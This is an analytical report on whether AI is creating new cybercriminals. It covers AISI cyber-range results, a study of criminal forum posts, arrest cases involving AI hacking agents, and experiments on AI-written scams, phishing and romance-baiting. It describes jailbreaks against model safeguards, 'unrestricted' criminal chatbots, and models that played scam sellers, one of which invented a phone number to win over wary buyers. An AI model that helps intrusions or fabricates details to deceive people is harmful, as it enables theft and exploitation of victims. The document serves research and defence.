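AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, estimated that time horizons for cyber tasks were doubling about every eight months. By February 2026, AISI had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Time horizons would grow 2.8-fold a year at the first rate and 5.9-fold at the second. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, separately estimated a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

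Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat AISI's faster trend. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and that GPT-5.5 did nearly as well. Each of these tasks would take an expert at least eight hours. AISI had limited how much text the models could process, because without the limit they succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon.

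The exact doubling time is uncertain because AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest, and because only six of the tasks are long. But leaving out any single model keeps the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the rapid growth doesn't depend on any one model.

AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take an expert roughly 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, and a newer version succeeded in six out of ten attempts. The range is weakly defended, and its designers deliberately left a way through.

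The institute then built a harder range called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model released in July, failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the median run as 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for the older GPT-6 Astra.

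Real products are still harder to attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, gives the model's success rates on real software and hardware: 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored between 14% and 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category.

An ordinary customer can't rent all the capabilities measured in these tests, because AISI tested the OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards and vets anyone who wants broader help with cybersecurity. An offender who can't get round the safeguards could wait for an open-weight model to catch up. AISI estimated in July 2026 that this took four to seven months. RAND's retest is a better guide to what a beginner could already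 buy, but the models it used are now more than half a year old.

### From exercises to crime

Practice networks lack active defenders. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no security team watching for intruders, and it was smaller than most company networks. Thesis9 reports that a configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, as if an attacker already had a foothold. AISI designed its earlier ranges to start after the break-in. The results are therefore better evidence of what an agent can do once inside a network than of whether it can get in unnoticed. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include active defenders, who may also be using AI.

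The exercises also leave out the choice of target. Participants know which system to attack, and in most exercises they know that a way in exists. A beginner looking at a real company doesn't know whether another six hours of work will bring him any closer to breaking in, although an agent greatly reduces the effort those hours take.

The participants also don't risk prison. If they fail to break into a practice network, they lose only time, whereas a failed attack on a bank may leave evidence. Some people who would happily try an exercise would therefore never try the crime. Criminals have already used AI in real intrusions, but an experiment can't show how many more people are willing to do so.

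Volunteers may perform better or worse than would-be offenders. People who sign up for a day of cybersecurity puzzles are probably more patient and more interested in computers than most people who want easy money. But a criminal could keep trying for weeks and has the prospect of a large payment, while Yu and colleagues paid each participant 1,000 yuan whatever the result.

Experiments can also understate the danger, because a criminal can choose among thousands of victims and may need only one. Suppose an agent gets into one company in a hundred and each attempt costs $20. A researcher who ran ten attempts would have a 90% chance of seeing only failures. A criminal who spent $2,000 on a hundred companies would have a 63% chance of getting into at least one, if nobody stopped him first.

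For crimes committed for profit, the largest omission is that none of these experiments measured whether a beginner with an agent could get paid. An exercise ends when the participant finds the hidden prize, but an extortionist at the same point still has to work out which files matter, persuade the victim to pay and launder the payment. Many LockBit affiliates got as far as negotiating and apparently were never paid. An agent could help by sorting the files and drafting the messages.

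## Whether AI brings in new offenders or makes existing ones more productive

RAND's agent broke into practice networks when given simple instructions that contained almost no expertise. Premise 5, that motivated people will use such help, covers both people who already commit cybercrime and people who want to but have lacked the skill. The first group clearly uses AI. There is little evidence about the second, and in most known cases the offender either already had some technical skill or has not been identified.

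### What members of criminal forums wrote about AI

The most thorough study of AI use among ordinary cybercriminals is *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, which Jack Hughes, Ben Collier and Daniel Thomas of the universities of Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde first released in March 2026. They searched CrimeBB, a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels, for terms such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding". They kept the 97,895 matching threads that began from November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 10 December 2025.

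The researchers used software to sort the threads by topic and then studied 3,203 of them closely. They chose 300 at random and 300 from across the topics, and a language model picked the other 2,603 as relevant to AI-assisted coding. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions.

The language model's selection was misleading on its own because it favoured long conversations about coding and missed more common uses of AI. The researchers also asked it to label threads in which AI had helped someone overcome a barrier, but nearly all of its labels were wrong. The findings about skill therefore rest on the researchers' judgement of the threads they read, and don't show what share of beginners AI helped.

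Hughes and colleagues compared what they read with two imagined futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", AI agents take over most of the jobs in a criminal business, so one person can do what used to take a gang. In "vibercrime", criminals use AI for coding and routine tasks, but their businesses work much as before. The name comes from vibe coding, describing a program in ordinary language and letting an AI write it. Vibercrime could still bring in newcomers, who would sell a glut of bad software they didn't understand.

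Up to the end of 2025, the forums showed a weak form of vibercrime. People who could already program saved time by asking a chatbot about errors instead of looking them up. For beginners, chatbots were little better than scripts other people had written. A script that has circulated on a forum for months usually works, but a new program written by a chatbot may contain mistakes that a beginner can't find. One forum user warned that people who don't know the basics won't be able to tell which part of the code broke, or even how to ask GPT to fix it. The novices in RAND's chatbot trial may have had the same trouble.

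Experienced members sometimes mocked such attempts. When someone posted instructions for using the Chinese model DeepSeek to disguise malware, another member replied that a security analyst facing opponents like this could finish the day's work in an hour.

Hughes and colleagues think AI changed so little because a lack of technical skill wasn't holding most cybercriminals back. Most cybercrime already uses borrowed code, and success depends more on organising, marketing and getting paid. If so, premise 2 is partly wrong for common cybercrimes, since many people who stayed out must have lacked something other than technical ability. The argument is less convincing for breaking into a well-run company, where a borrowed script may not be enough.

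Criminals also sold their own chatbots, such as WormGPT, which they advertised as having no safety rules. Many forum members asked for free access, but the researchers found no significant evidence that beginners succeeded with these chatbots. When the apparent developers of one such product left the market, they called it "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT".

Safeguards on mainstream models seem to have helped too. From late 2024, forum members complained that jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) were hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Some switched to models they could run themselves, but these were slower and less capable.

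Another obstacle was that new members wanted company and recognition as much as knowledge, and some resented having to read AI-written posts. A chatbot can teach hacking but doesn't offer the friendship that draws people into it. This would matter less to someone who only wants money.

The study covers only forums that anyone can join, so it provides little evidence about closed groups or people who work alone. Successful offenders also have good reason to keep quiet. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI had worked well, somebody would have started selling tools or lessons based on it, and they found no serious market for either. That argument is reasonable for methods that take effort to develop, but weaker for agents, because an offender who can rent one from an AI company has less need to buy anything on a forum. For example, when people asked for bots to browse online marketplaces,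 the researchers saw others tell them to use the AI companies' own products.

### Whether the forum findings still hold

Most of these posts predate the agents that RAND tested, which ran on models available in April 2026. An updated version of the study adds posts up to 10 July 2026, bringing the total to 175,290 threads. If the two searches are comparable, 44% of the threads came from the last seven months of the nearly four-year period. Some of the recent increase may come from changes in what the archive collects.

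From January 2026, cybercriminals adopted Claude for coding on a large scale, as legitimate programmers did, so premise 5 is true for people already on the forums. But beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful out of it. Others said they had finished projects with AI but couldn't make money from them. Offenders used agents mainly for dull administration and for running fake accounts. Since everyone had AI help, it wasn't much of an advantage.

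Hughes and colleagues concluded that AI had not seriously disrupted the hacking side of cybercrime by mid-2026. Three pieces of evidence from around or after the end of their data suggest that this may be changing:

- In June, the security company Sophos reported that hackers on underground forums feared AI would take their work, according to Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Are Worried About AI Taking Their Jobs Too*. If their customers can get the same work from an AI, people without skill no longer need to hire someone who has it. But fear of losing work is not proof that customers have left.
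- In October, another security company, Bitsight, reported a 67% rise in talk about AI agents and an autonomous hacking tool for sale on criminal forums. Pogorelec (2026), in *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans*, explains that the tool runs on stolen API keys, the codes that give a program access to a paid AI model. The user gets the intelligence and somebody else gets the bill.
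- Also in October, the security company CrowdStrike warned that low-skilled hackers would probably become a lot more dangerous over the next 12 months, as Geller (2026), in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, reports.

The tool that Bitsight found is the most important of these because Hughes and colleagues had expected a market for such tools if AI really worked for criminals. But one product is not yet a market, and this one may not work. The forum researchers had noticed a rise in scams around AI itself, especially people selling access to Claude that they didn't have. CrowdStrike's warning is a forecast, and all three companies sell protection against hackers.

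Records of what offenders type into AI tools would be better evidence than their forum posts. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses such records, which the security group Cisco Talos collected from attackers' own computers. The attackers used ordinary products such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini, which fits the forum study's finding that criminals mostly use mainstream AI. Researchers who look only for special criminal tools will therefore miss most of the activity.

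### The South Korean ring

On 26 October 2026, Seoul police said they had arrested a man suspected of leading a ring that stole 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations, including hospitals, universities, golf courses and private schools that coach children for exams. Police called this the country's first arrest of a suspect in large-scale hacking with generative AI. No court has convicted anyone in the case.

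Some headlines made him sound like an ordinary person whom AI had turned into a hacker. 유 (2026), in *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취*, presented the case as "anyone can hack" becoming reality and emphasised that he had no IT degree. He is 32, studied arts and sports, and told police he had learned hacking from YouTube videos and blogs, according to 何 (2026), in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*.

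But from 2019 to 2022 he worked for a security company, carrying out mock attacks. The headline of Antipov (2026), *8,2 млн записей, 90 организаций, 1 бывший пентестер*, calls him a former penetration tester. He had more in common with the trained testers in Yu and colleagues' experiment than with RAND's novices. A degree is a poor measure of hacking skill, since so many hackers teach themselves.

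He also started without AI. The attacks began in September 2025, and for almost a year he used conventional scanning tools to look for weak websites. At the end of August 2026 he switched to a coding agent combined with ARTEX, a free Chinese program that uses language models to test a network's defences. He then broke into 60 companies in 44 days, from 31 August to 13 October.

#### How much faster he became

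Subtracting those 60 from the total leaves about 30 organisations in the first year. The two rates are:

- **Before AI:** 30 organisations in about 364 days, or one every 12 days.
- **With AI:** 60 organisations in 44 days, or one every 18 hours.

The second rate is about 16 times the first. The ratio is around 15 to 17 under any reasonable assumptions about when in September 2025 he started and how many more than 90 victims there were.

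AI probably doesn't account for the whole increase. He had a year of practice by then and may already have been speeding up. If 15 of the 30 early break-ins came in the last two months before he switched, he would have been breaking into one organisation every four days, and the jump at the end of August would be less than sixfold.

He also changed his targets. 박 (2026) reports in *'모두의 AI 해킹' 시대 왔나…개인정보 820만건 탈취 일당 덜미* that his attacks became indiscriminate once he used AI. An attacker who will take any victim can pick the easiest ones, so his average target may have been less secure than before. The victims overall included 21 golf courses and 12 private schools. If several used the same booking or enrolment software, a single flaw could have exposed many of them at once.

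The counts may be uneven, because police can reconstruct last month's break-ins more easily than last year's. Nobody has reported how many hours he worked in each period. But these problems would have to be very large to explain a sixteenfold increase without any help from AI.

The hacker could already break into organisations, so AI multiplied his output and did not give him a new ability. Seoul police, however, said the case showed that AI was lowering the barrier to entry and that large-scale hacking no longer required a professional organisation. They are right about the size of the group, since one hacker did what might once have taken several, but the case is not evidence that someone without his training could have done it.

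#### What the ring earned

During 13 months of crime, the ring of seven suspects threatened to publish the stolen data and demanded a total of 360 million won, about $270,000, from 38 organisations. The only payment was 300,000 won, about $225, from one organisation.

The average demand was about 9.5 million won ($7,000), which a hospital or university could probably have afforded. Although AI had made it easy to steal data, the ring still couldn't get victims to pay for its return. Its warnings of regulatory fines and damage to their reputations evidently didn't persuade them.

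On present evidence, a large increase in break-ins brought almost no money, but the ring may have had too little time to profit from the AI break-ins. The last of these came two days before the leader's arrest, and more than 50 victims had not received a demand. Police are also checking whether the ring published the data on the dark web or used it in other crimes, so its income could be higher.

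#### How police found him

The investigation began when a victim filed a complaint in June 2026, more than two months before he switched to AI. Similar complaints came in from different parts of the country, and police combined them into one case.

The ring's other members had telephoned victims' staff and sent them threats, so police had suspects to look for. Between July and September, police arrested five accomplices. In early October they caught a suspect in their twenties who had been giving orders over the messaging service Telegram. Police then identified the leader from records of the hacking, including server logs, and arrested him on 15 October. They used their own generative AI system to help analyse the evidence.

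His most productive weeks therefore came while police were already arresting his accomplices. He may have turned to AI partly because he was losing them, or he may not have known how close the police were. Either way, AI didn't remove the weaknesses that led police to him: a victim willing to complain, accomplices they could arrest, and records on a server.

Only 15 of about 90 victims had reported a break-in by the time police announced the case. If the person who complained in June had not done so, the investigation might have started much later.

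### Other known cases

**Bandai Channel.** In July 2026, Japanese police arrested a 15-year-old suspected of attacking the anime streaming service Bandai Channel. IBTimes UK's *How a 15-Year-Old Used ChatGPT to Wipe 46,812 Accounts* (2026) reports that he allegedly used ChatGPT to build the software for an attack that deleted 46,812 accounts. He faces a charge of obstructing business. He told police he had no grudge against the company.

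Of these cases, his is the most likely example of AI helping a young person into serious cybercrime, but he had also taught himself to program. He might have been able to delete accounts in bulk without ChatGPT, only more slowly. Like a booter attack, his crime left no stolen money to launder, and the booter precedent suggests that newcomers would take up such crimes first.

Anthropic's threat report of August 2025 describes someone who used Claude to develop ransomware and sold it to other criminals. The seller seemed to depend on AI to make the software work. If Anthropic is right, this is the clearest case of AI supplying an ability that an offender lacked. But Anthropic could see only what the person did with Claude, and someone who asks for help with everything may be able to do part of it alone.

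Selling the ransomware to other criminals is an example of the "capability packaging" that *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* predicts. But cheap ransomware was already on sale, so another supplier would not necessarily bring in many new offenders.

In late September and early October 2026, someone broke into systems at several South Korean financial institutions, including Hana Bank, KB Kookmin Bank and Shinhan Bank. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports that the breaches affected at least seven institutions and exposed the data of 68,000 people. President Lee Jae Myung said that AI now made it easy to hack "even without specialized skills".

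The evidence about the attacker doesn't support that description very well. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) summarises CrowdStrike's analysis of files from the attacker's servers. The attacker used ARTEX with several AI models, mainly DeepSeek, and in one session asked Claude to write a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher who had studied at South China University of Technology. If the CV accurately described the attacker, the attacker had training and may have been looking for a job. But the details could also have been invented for a false identity.

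The attacker also asked Claude where people trade stolen Korean data. Someone who regularly sold such data would presumably know, so the attacker may have been a capable hacker new to that trade. CrowdStrike thinks the motive was probably money, but nobody has established who the attacker was or how much data they took.

The cheapest of these campaigns, which involved more than 100 company websites, was discovered because a hacker left a control panel open to the internet. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, was looking for exposed copies of Cairn, a free program that coordinates several AI agents. He found about two dozen being used maliciously and could watch the hackers at work. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes the most prolific of these hackers.

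This person, a Chinese speaker, started on 25 September and gave the agents fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions. By mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded with over 100, including those of the tractor maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. A successful break-in usually took about 23 hours. Fagerland put the total cost of the AI at roughly $5,000, or $50 per successful break-in.

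That is about $4 per attempt, and one in 12 succeeded. The hypothetical criminal in the discussion of experiments paid $20 per attempt and succeeded once in 100, so the real campaign was far more efficient. But some of the sites held little of value. The appliance maker SharkNinja's site carried only product support information, and Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive data. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took.

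Nobody knows how skilled this hacker was. The instructions were short, which might suggest a beginner who left everything to the agents, but they set out preferred methods of attack, which a complete beginner wouldn't have. Fagerland was impressed by some of the agents' techniques and said this was "not script kiddie stuff" (the term for novices who run other people's tools), but his remark applies to the agents and not necessarily to the person who used them.

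| Case | Prior skill | What AI supplied | Gain | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean ring | Three years of mock attacks at a security company | Searching for weaknesses and breaking in | About 16 times as many break-ins per day | One victim paid about $225; police arrested the suspected leader |
| Bandai Channel | Self-taught programmer | Help building the attack software | Unknown | 46,812 accounts deleted, no known profit; police arrested a 15-year-old |
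| Ransomware seller | Apparently too little to build the product alone | Much of the software development | Possibly a new ability | Ransomware on sale to other criminals |
| Korean banks | Unknown, possibly a technical degree | Much of the hacking, and advice on where to sell data | Unknown | Data on at least 68,000 people exposed; attacker unidentified |
| Company websites | Unknown | Almost all of the hacking | Over 100 break-ins for about $5,000 | Profit unknown; hacker unidentified |

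Other recent cases involve people who were probably offenders already. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes affiliates who targeted an estimated 62 organisations with AI agents, while a person approved the agents' actions. These affiliates seem to have kept more control than the website hacker, who gave up almost all of it. KillSec, which reportedly used AI for routine work, was also an existing group. Zorz's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) reports that a group of Chinese-speaking attackers used Cairn to gain access to, or data from, 10 of at least 19 targets, but the attackers' backgrounds are unclear.

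Taken at face value, the cases suggest that AI does more to make existing offenders productive than to bring in new ones. The South Korean is the only offender whose output can be compared before and after AI, and he was already a hacker. The ransomware seller, and possibly the Japanese teenager, are evidence that AI brings in new offenders. Two people are enough to show that AI can help someone into sophisticated crime, but not that it does so often.

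### New offenders who already had the skill

The forum posts offer some support for the idea that layoffs could push programmers into cybercrime. Discussion of AI and jobs rose sharply in 2025. One freelance web developer complained that the market had filled with people who let AI write their projects and called themselves professionals. In 2026, members reported falling prices for software work and a shortage of freelance jobs.

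In Lochner's model, lower legal pay makes crime more attractive to skilled people. A programmer who turned to crime for this reason would be a new offender, so the effect would be on the extensive margin. But this effect does not depend on premise 4, and refusing to help beginners hack would do nothing to stop it.

The South Korean suspect's case is only suggestive evidence that security testers who lose work to AI turn to crime. He moved from legal security work to crime, but he had left the security company by the end of 2022, before AI could do much of a tester's job, and the attacks began almost three years later. The published accounts don't explain why he left or what he did in between. The forum posts are also only suggestive, because someone who complains about a lack of clients on a hacking forum may never break into a company.

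### Cases that nobody knows about

How a case is discovered affects which offenders we hear about. Police found the South Korean through his accomplices, a method that only finds people who have them. Anthropic found the ransomware seller among its own customers, which would miss anyone who runs an open-weight model at home. Fagerland found hackers who had left their control panels exposed. A careful person who works alone, runs a model on their own computer and never contacts the victim would not appear in any of these sources.

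Most hacking cases in South Korea end without a suspect. 서울신문's *한 해 3500건 발생해도, 해킹 검거율 고작 23%* (2026) reports that police cleared 22.8% of the hacking cases recorded from 2020 to 2025. Many victims never go to the police. If only one victim in six reported a break-in, as in the South Korean ring, and police cleared 22.8% of the reports, they would find a suspect for about one break-in in 26. One unusual ring can't establish a national reporting rate, but if many victims don't report, the share of all break-ins that lead to a suspect must be well below 22.8%.

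It's unclear whether known cases overstate or understate the share of beginners. Beginners probably make more mistakes, so police should catch more of them per crime. If nothing else affected who gets caught, the shortage of beginners among known cases would be strong evidence that there are few of them.

Beginners may commit fewer and smaller crimes, which makes them easier to miss. Suppose 100 beginners and 100 experienced hackers use AI agents. Each beginner breaks into one company and each experienced hacker breaks into 20, and every break-in has a 1% chance of exposing the person responsible. On average, one beginner and 18 experienced hackers will be exposed. About 95% of the exposed offenders will be experienced, even though half of all offenders are beginners.

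News coverage also distorts the picture, because reporters and security companies prefer large attacks and surprising offenders. A 15-year-old or a hacker with an arts and sports degree gets more attention than a 35-year-old programmer. Hughes and colleagues also warn that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments with AI as a major trend. Meanwhile, thousands of beginners could spend an evening with an AI agent, fail to break into anything and give up without making the news.

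A better test would compare the backgrounds of everyone suspected of hacking before and after agents became common. Dutch researchers have already linked suspects to records of their jobs and studies, so they could check whether more suspects now have no technical training and no criminal record. A rise would suggest that AI was bringing in new people, unless police had become better at catching beginners. The answer will take time. Police arrested the South Korean suspect 13 months after his first attacks, so people who began offending with AI agents this autumn may not appear in the records until late 2027.

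## How AI changes the quality and cost of scams

Most known cases of AI-assisted crime involve breaking into computers. Scammers need much less technical skill than hackers, because their victims hand over the money themselves. They do need fluent language, patience and a lot of time to talk to people, most of whom will never pay. AI can supply all of these cheaply, so it could change who commits scams even if it does little to help beginners hack.

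### Why a crude email can be the better one

Scam emails about secret fortunes in West Africa look incompetent. In one online collection of them, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money, although the name alone warns many readers off. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, argued that the absurd story saves the scammer money. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but the scammer has to talk to everyone who replies, and anyone who asks questions for a week and then backs out has wasted his time. An absurd story puts such people off at the start, so those who still reply are unusually likely to pay.

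Herley's model gives the scammer's profit as

profit = N × [d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·C]

N is the number of people who receive the email, and d is the share of them who would pay if the scammer worked on them. A share t of these potential payers reply, as does a share f of everyone else. G is the net gain from someone who pays, and C is the cost of a conversation with someone who doesn't.

If everybody replied, t and f would both be 1, and the scam would make money only if d exceeded C ÷ (G + C). If 1% of people were potential payers, each would have to bring in more than 99 times the cost of a wasted conversation. If conversations cost nothing, one payer would make the scam profitable.

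An example with invented numbers illustrates what happens in between. A scammer emails a million people, of whom 100 would pay him $1,000 each. A crude story gets replies from 20 of those 100 and from 80 other people. A polished story gets replies from 60 of the 100 and from 3,940 others. Each conversation costs $20 if a person handles it or $0.20 if an AI does.

| Email | Replies | Victims who pay | Profit at $20 per conversation | Profit at $0.20 per conversation |
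|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude | 100 | 20 | $18,000 | $19,980 |
| Polished | 4,000 | 60 | −$20,000 | $59,200 |

When each conversation costs $20, the polished email loses money, even though it finds three times as many victims. It becomes more profitable than the crude one once a conversation costs less than about $10. A scammer who switches to AI but keeps his old email gains only 11%. Most of the benefit comes from using a believable story and talking to people who previously weren't worth talking to, so cheap conversation should produce scams that are better written and aimed at more people.

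The example assumes that AI persuades as well as a person does and that the scammer can collect from 60 victims as easily as from 20. Collecting from more victims may be harder, because moving the money was already a bottleneck. Herley also assumes that the risk of arrest is negligible, but any of the 3,940 people who talked to the scammer and didn't pay might report his account. Herley's model is a theory of why scammers write as they do. He didn't measure what their conversations cost, and some scammers may just copy emails that worked for somebody else.

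### What a conversation costs now

In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, Squire (2026) measured the cost of a small, common scam. The seller offers free garden furniture online, asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance and never delivers. Squire, who works for the security company F-Secure, told ten AI models to play the seller and used no tricks to get past their safeguards. The same models also played the buyers, who ranged from credulous to guarded.

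The buyer paid in 737 of 1,200 conversations. Running both sides of every conversation cost $18.12 in total, or about 1.5 cents each, far below the 20 cents in the invented example. But these chats were short, and the buyers usually paid by the third turn.

The payment rate is weak evidence about real people, because the buyers were software instructed to act as if they wanted the furniture and had information indicating that they were in a simulation. The sellers' behaviour is more informative. Grok refused every time, and Claude Opus mostly agreed to accept payment on delivery, which left the buyer safe. Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, went along with most of the scams. When guarded buyers requested proof that the seller was a real person, Kimi made up a phone number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16. An offender needs only one compliant model, so refusals by the strictest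 models protect few people.

Cheap AI conversation also weakens one of the defences Herley proposed. He suggested flooding scammers with fake victims, who would use up their time and make real victims harder to find. AI makes fake victims cheap, and *Send to which account?* (2025) evaluates a system that used them on real scammers for five months. But wasting a scammer's time does him little harm if AI holds his conversations for him. Against such a scammer, fake victims are more useful for learning which bank accounts and cryptocurrency wallets he uses, so that somebody can block them.

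### Phishing emails

AI could also personalise the first message, which used to require a person to research each target. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 101 people recruited around universities. An AI tool looked each person up online and wrote them an email. The 2024 experiment used models from that year, mainly GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

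In one study, ordinary scam emails got 12% of recipients to click a link. Emails by human experts and fully automated AI emails each got 54%, and automated emails that a person had checked got 56%. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for the fully automated emails could be anywhere from about 35% to 73%, which is too wide a range to establish that AI had caught up with experts. The participants had also signed up to receive "targeted marketing emails" and had told the researchers where they worked or studied.

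*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment that found a smaller effect. The researchers sent test emails to 7,741 staff at a German university as part of its security training. They used free models running on their own computers and started with only each person's email address.

| Type of email | Emails delivered | Share who clicked |
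|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalising emails with AI almost triples the click rate. That is probably too high, because most of the people who got generic emails had no information about themselves online, and such people may read their email differently or hardly at all. The researchers also sent generic emails to about 600 people who had a public profile, and roughly 6% of them clicked. The click rate for AI-personalised emails was about 1.7 times as high as in this group.

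The human expert did far better than the AI, although this result comes from one senior security researcher, who spent seven minutes on each target and wrote to only 99 people. If an hour of such work costs $20, each click costs nearly $10. The AI emails cost about three cents each, or 30 cents per click. The expert is therefore still the better choice for an attacker who wants to get into one particular company, but the AI is better for getting a thousand clicks from anybody.

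BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary by the Berlin institute where some of the researchers work, suggests that real attacks would do better, because the staff had received a warning and the models were simple. But the university let the test emails through its spam filter, which a criminal can't arrange. AI is also improving filters. In the study by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97% of the phishing emails in a set of 381 without flagging any genuine ones.

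Older people are a more realistic target for many scams than university staff. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 of them (11%) clicked a link at least once. The test shows that some older people will click a link in a chatbot-written email, even when they know they are in a study about email. It didn't include human-written emails for comparison, so it can't show that AI made the emails more effective. One of the 12, an 85-year-old retired doctor, said his bank had recently stopped him from losing money to a real scam.

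All of these studies measure clicks, which don't show how many people would go on to pay. In a smaller study, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated AI-written emails as somewhat more realistic than real phishing emails (4.17 versus 3.77).

AI helps beginners mostly with language. Someone who writes poor English can now send emails as good as an average phisher's, and better ones if he has the AI look up his targets. He still won't match an expert who spends a few minutes on each victim.

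### Synthetic voices

A phone call puts more pressure on a victim than an email does, but a call centre needs staff who sound convincing. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 short scam calls to 22 people. Two American men had recorded half of the calls, and a commercial service had generated the other half from the same scripts. The listeners correctly identified 37.5% of the calls as human or AI, or six out of 16, compared with the eight expected from guessing. Most listeners took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI.

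The test used only two human speakers and two AI voices, so something odd about one recording could explain why people did worse than chance. The safer conclusion is that they couldn't tell the AI voices from the human ones. The calls lasted 10 to 15 seconds, so nobody had to hold a conversation, and the voices belonged to strangers.

Imitating somebody the victim knows is harder, but it no longer takes much material. According to *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Threats* (2026), an attacker can clone a voice from less than 30 seconds of audio. The survey lists two early cases. In 2019, fraudsters imitated a German chief executive's voice to get $243,000 from a British energy subsidiary, and in 2020 a cloned director's voice helped persuade a bank manager in the United Arab Emirates to release $35 million.

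Both thefts happened before ChatGPT existed, and besides faking a voice, the thieves had to know whom to call, what payment would seem normal and where to send millions of dollars. A beginner is more likely to clone the voice of someone's grandchild from a video and ask for a few thousand dollars. That takes much less preparation, but none of these studies tested whether it fools people.

### Inside the romance-baiting compounds

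In romance-baiting, scammers build an emotional relationship with a victim over weeks, then steer them into a fake investment. This takes more conversation than almost any other crime, so it is the best place to look for AI replacing labour. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. The group included 115 low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 more senior people, including managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

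Crime syndicates run these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected sites in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines. Many workers arrive through trafficking or false job offers. Managers punish those who miss quotas and charge workers for basic amenities to keep them in debt.

The work has three stages:

1. In the "hook", workers send "wrong number" texts or messages on dating apps, find out whether the person has money and seems lonely, and drop those who don't look promising.
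2. In the "line", they chat with the victim every day for weeks or months, using scripts and an invented life story.
3. In the "sinker", a senior specialist takes over, shows the victim small profits on a fake investment site, often with real withdrawals, and then presses for larger sums.

In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages. The rest were managers and specialists, who handled the final extraction, the technology and the laundering. Other compounds may divide the work differently.

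All 34 scam insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work to translate messages, improve their tone or draft replies from the chat history. Workers also used face-swapping software on video calls, which let a whole team share one persona. But nobody described an AI running the entire "line" stage. Insiders said trafficked labour was still cheaper than AI, and they considered the last stage too important to hand over.

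#### The seven-day trial

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an AI could build trust on its own. Thirty-two volunteers, mostly from a university community, enrolled, and 22 finished. Each exchanged text messages with two partners for a week, believing both were people. One was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods. The other was an AI agent, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, that waited before replying, made typing errors and went offline at night.

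On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten people (46%) installed it for the AI and four (18%) for the human. Participants also rated the AI higher on trust and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One called its companionship "almost addictive".

Ten people said yes to the AI and four said yes to the human, which is weak evidence of a difference. The same 22 people received both requests, so the strength of the result depends on how many said yes to both. If all four who said yes to the human also said yes to the AI, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time. If none of them did, it would do so about 18% of the time. The paper doesn't report this number. The evidence for the higher trust scores is statistically stronger.

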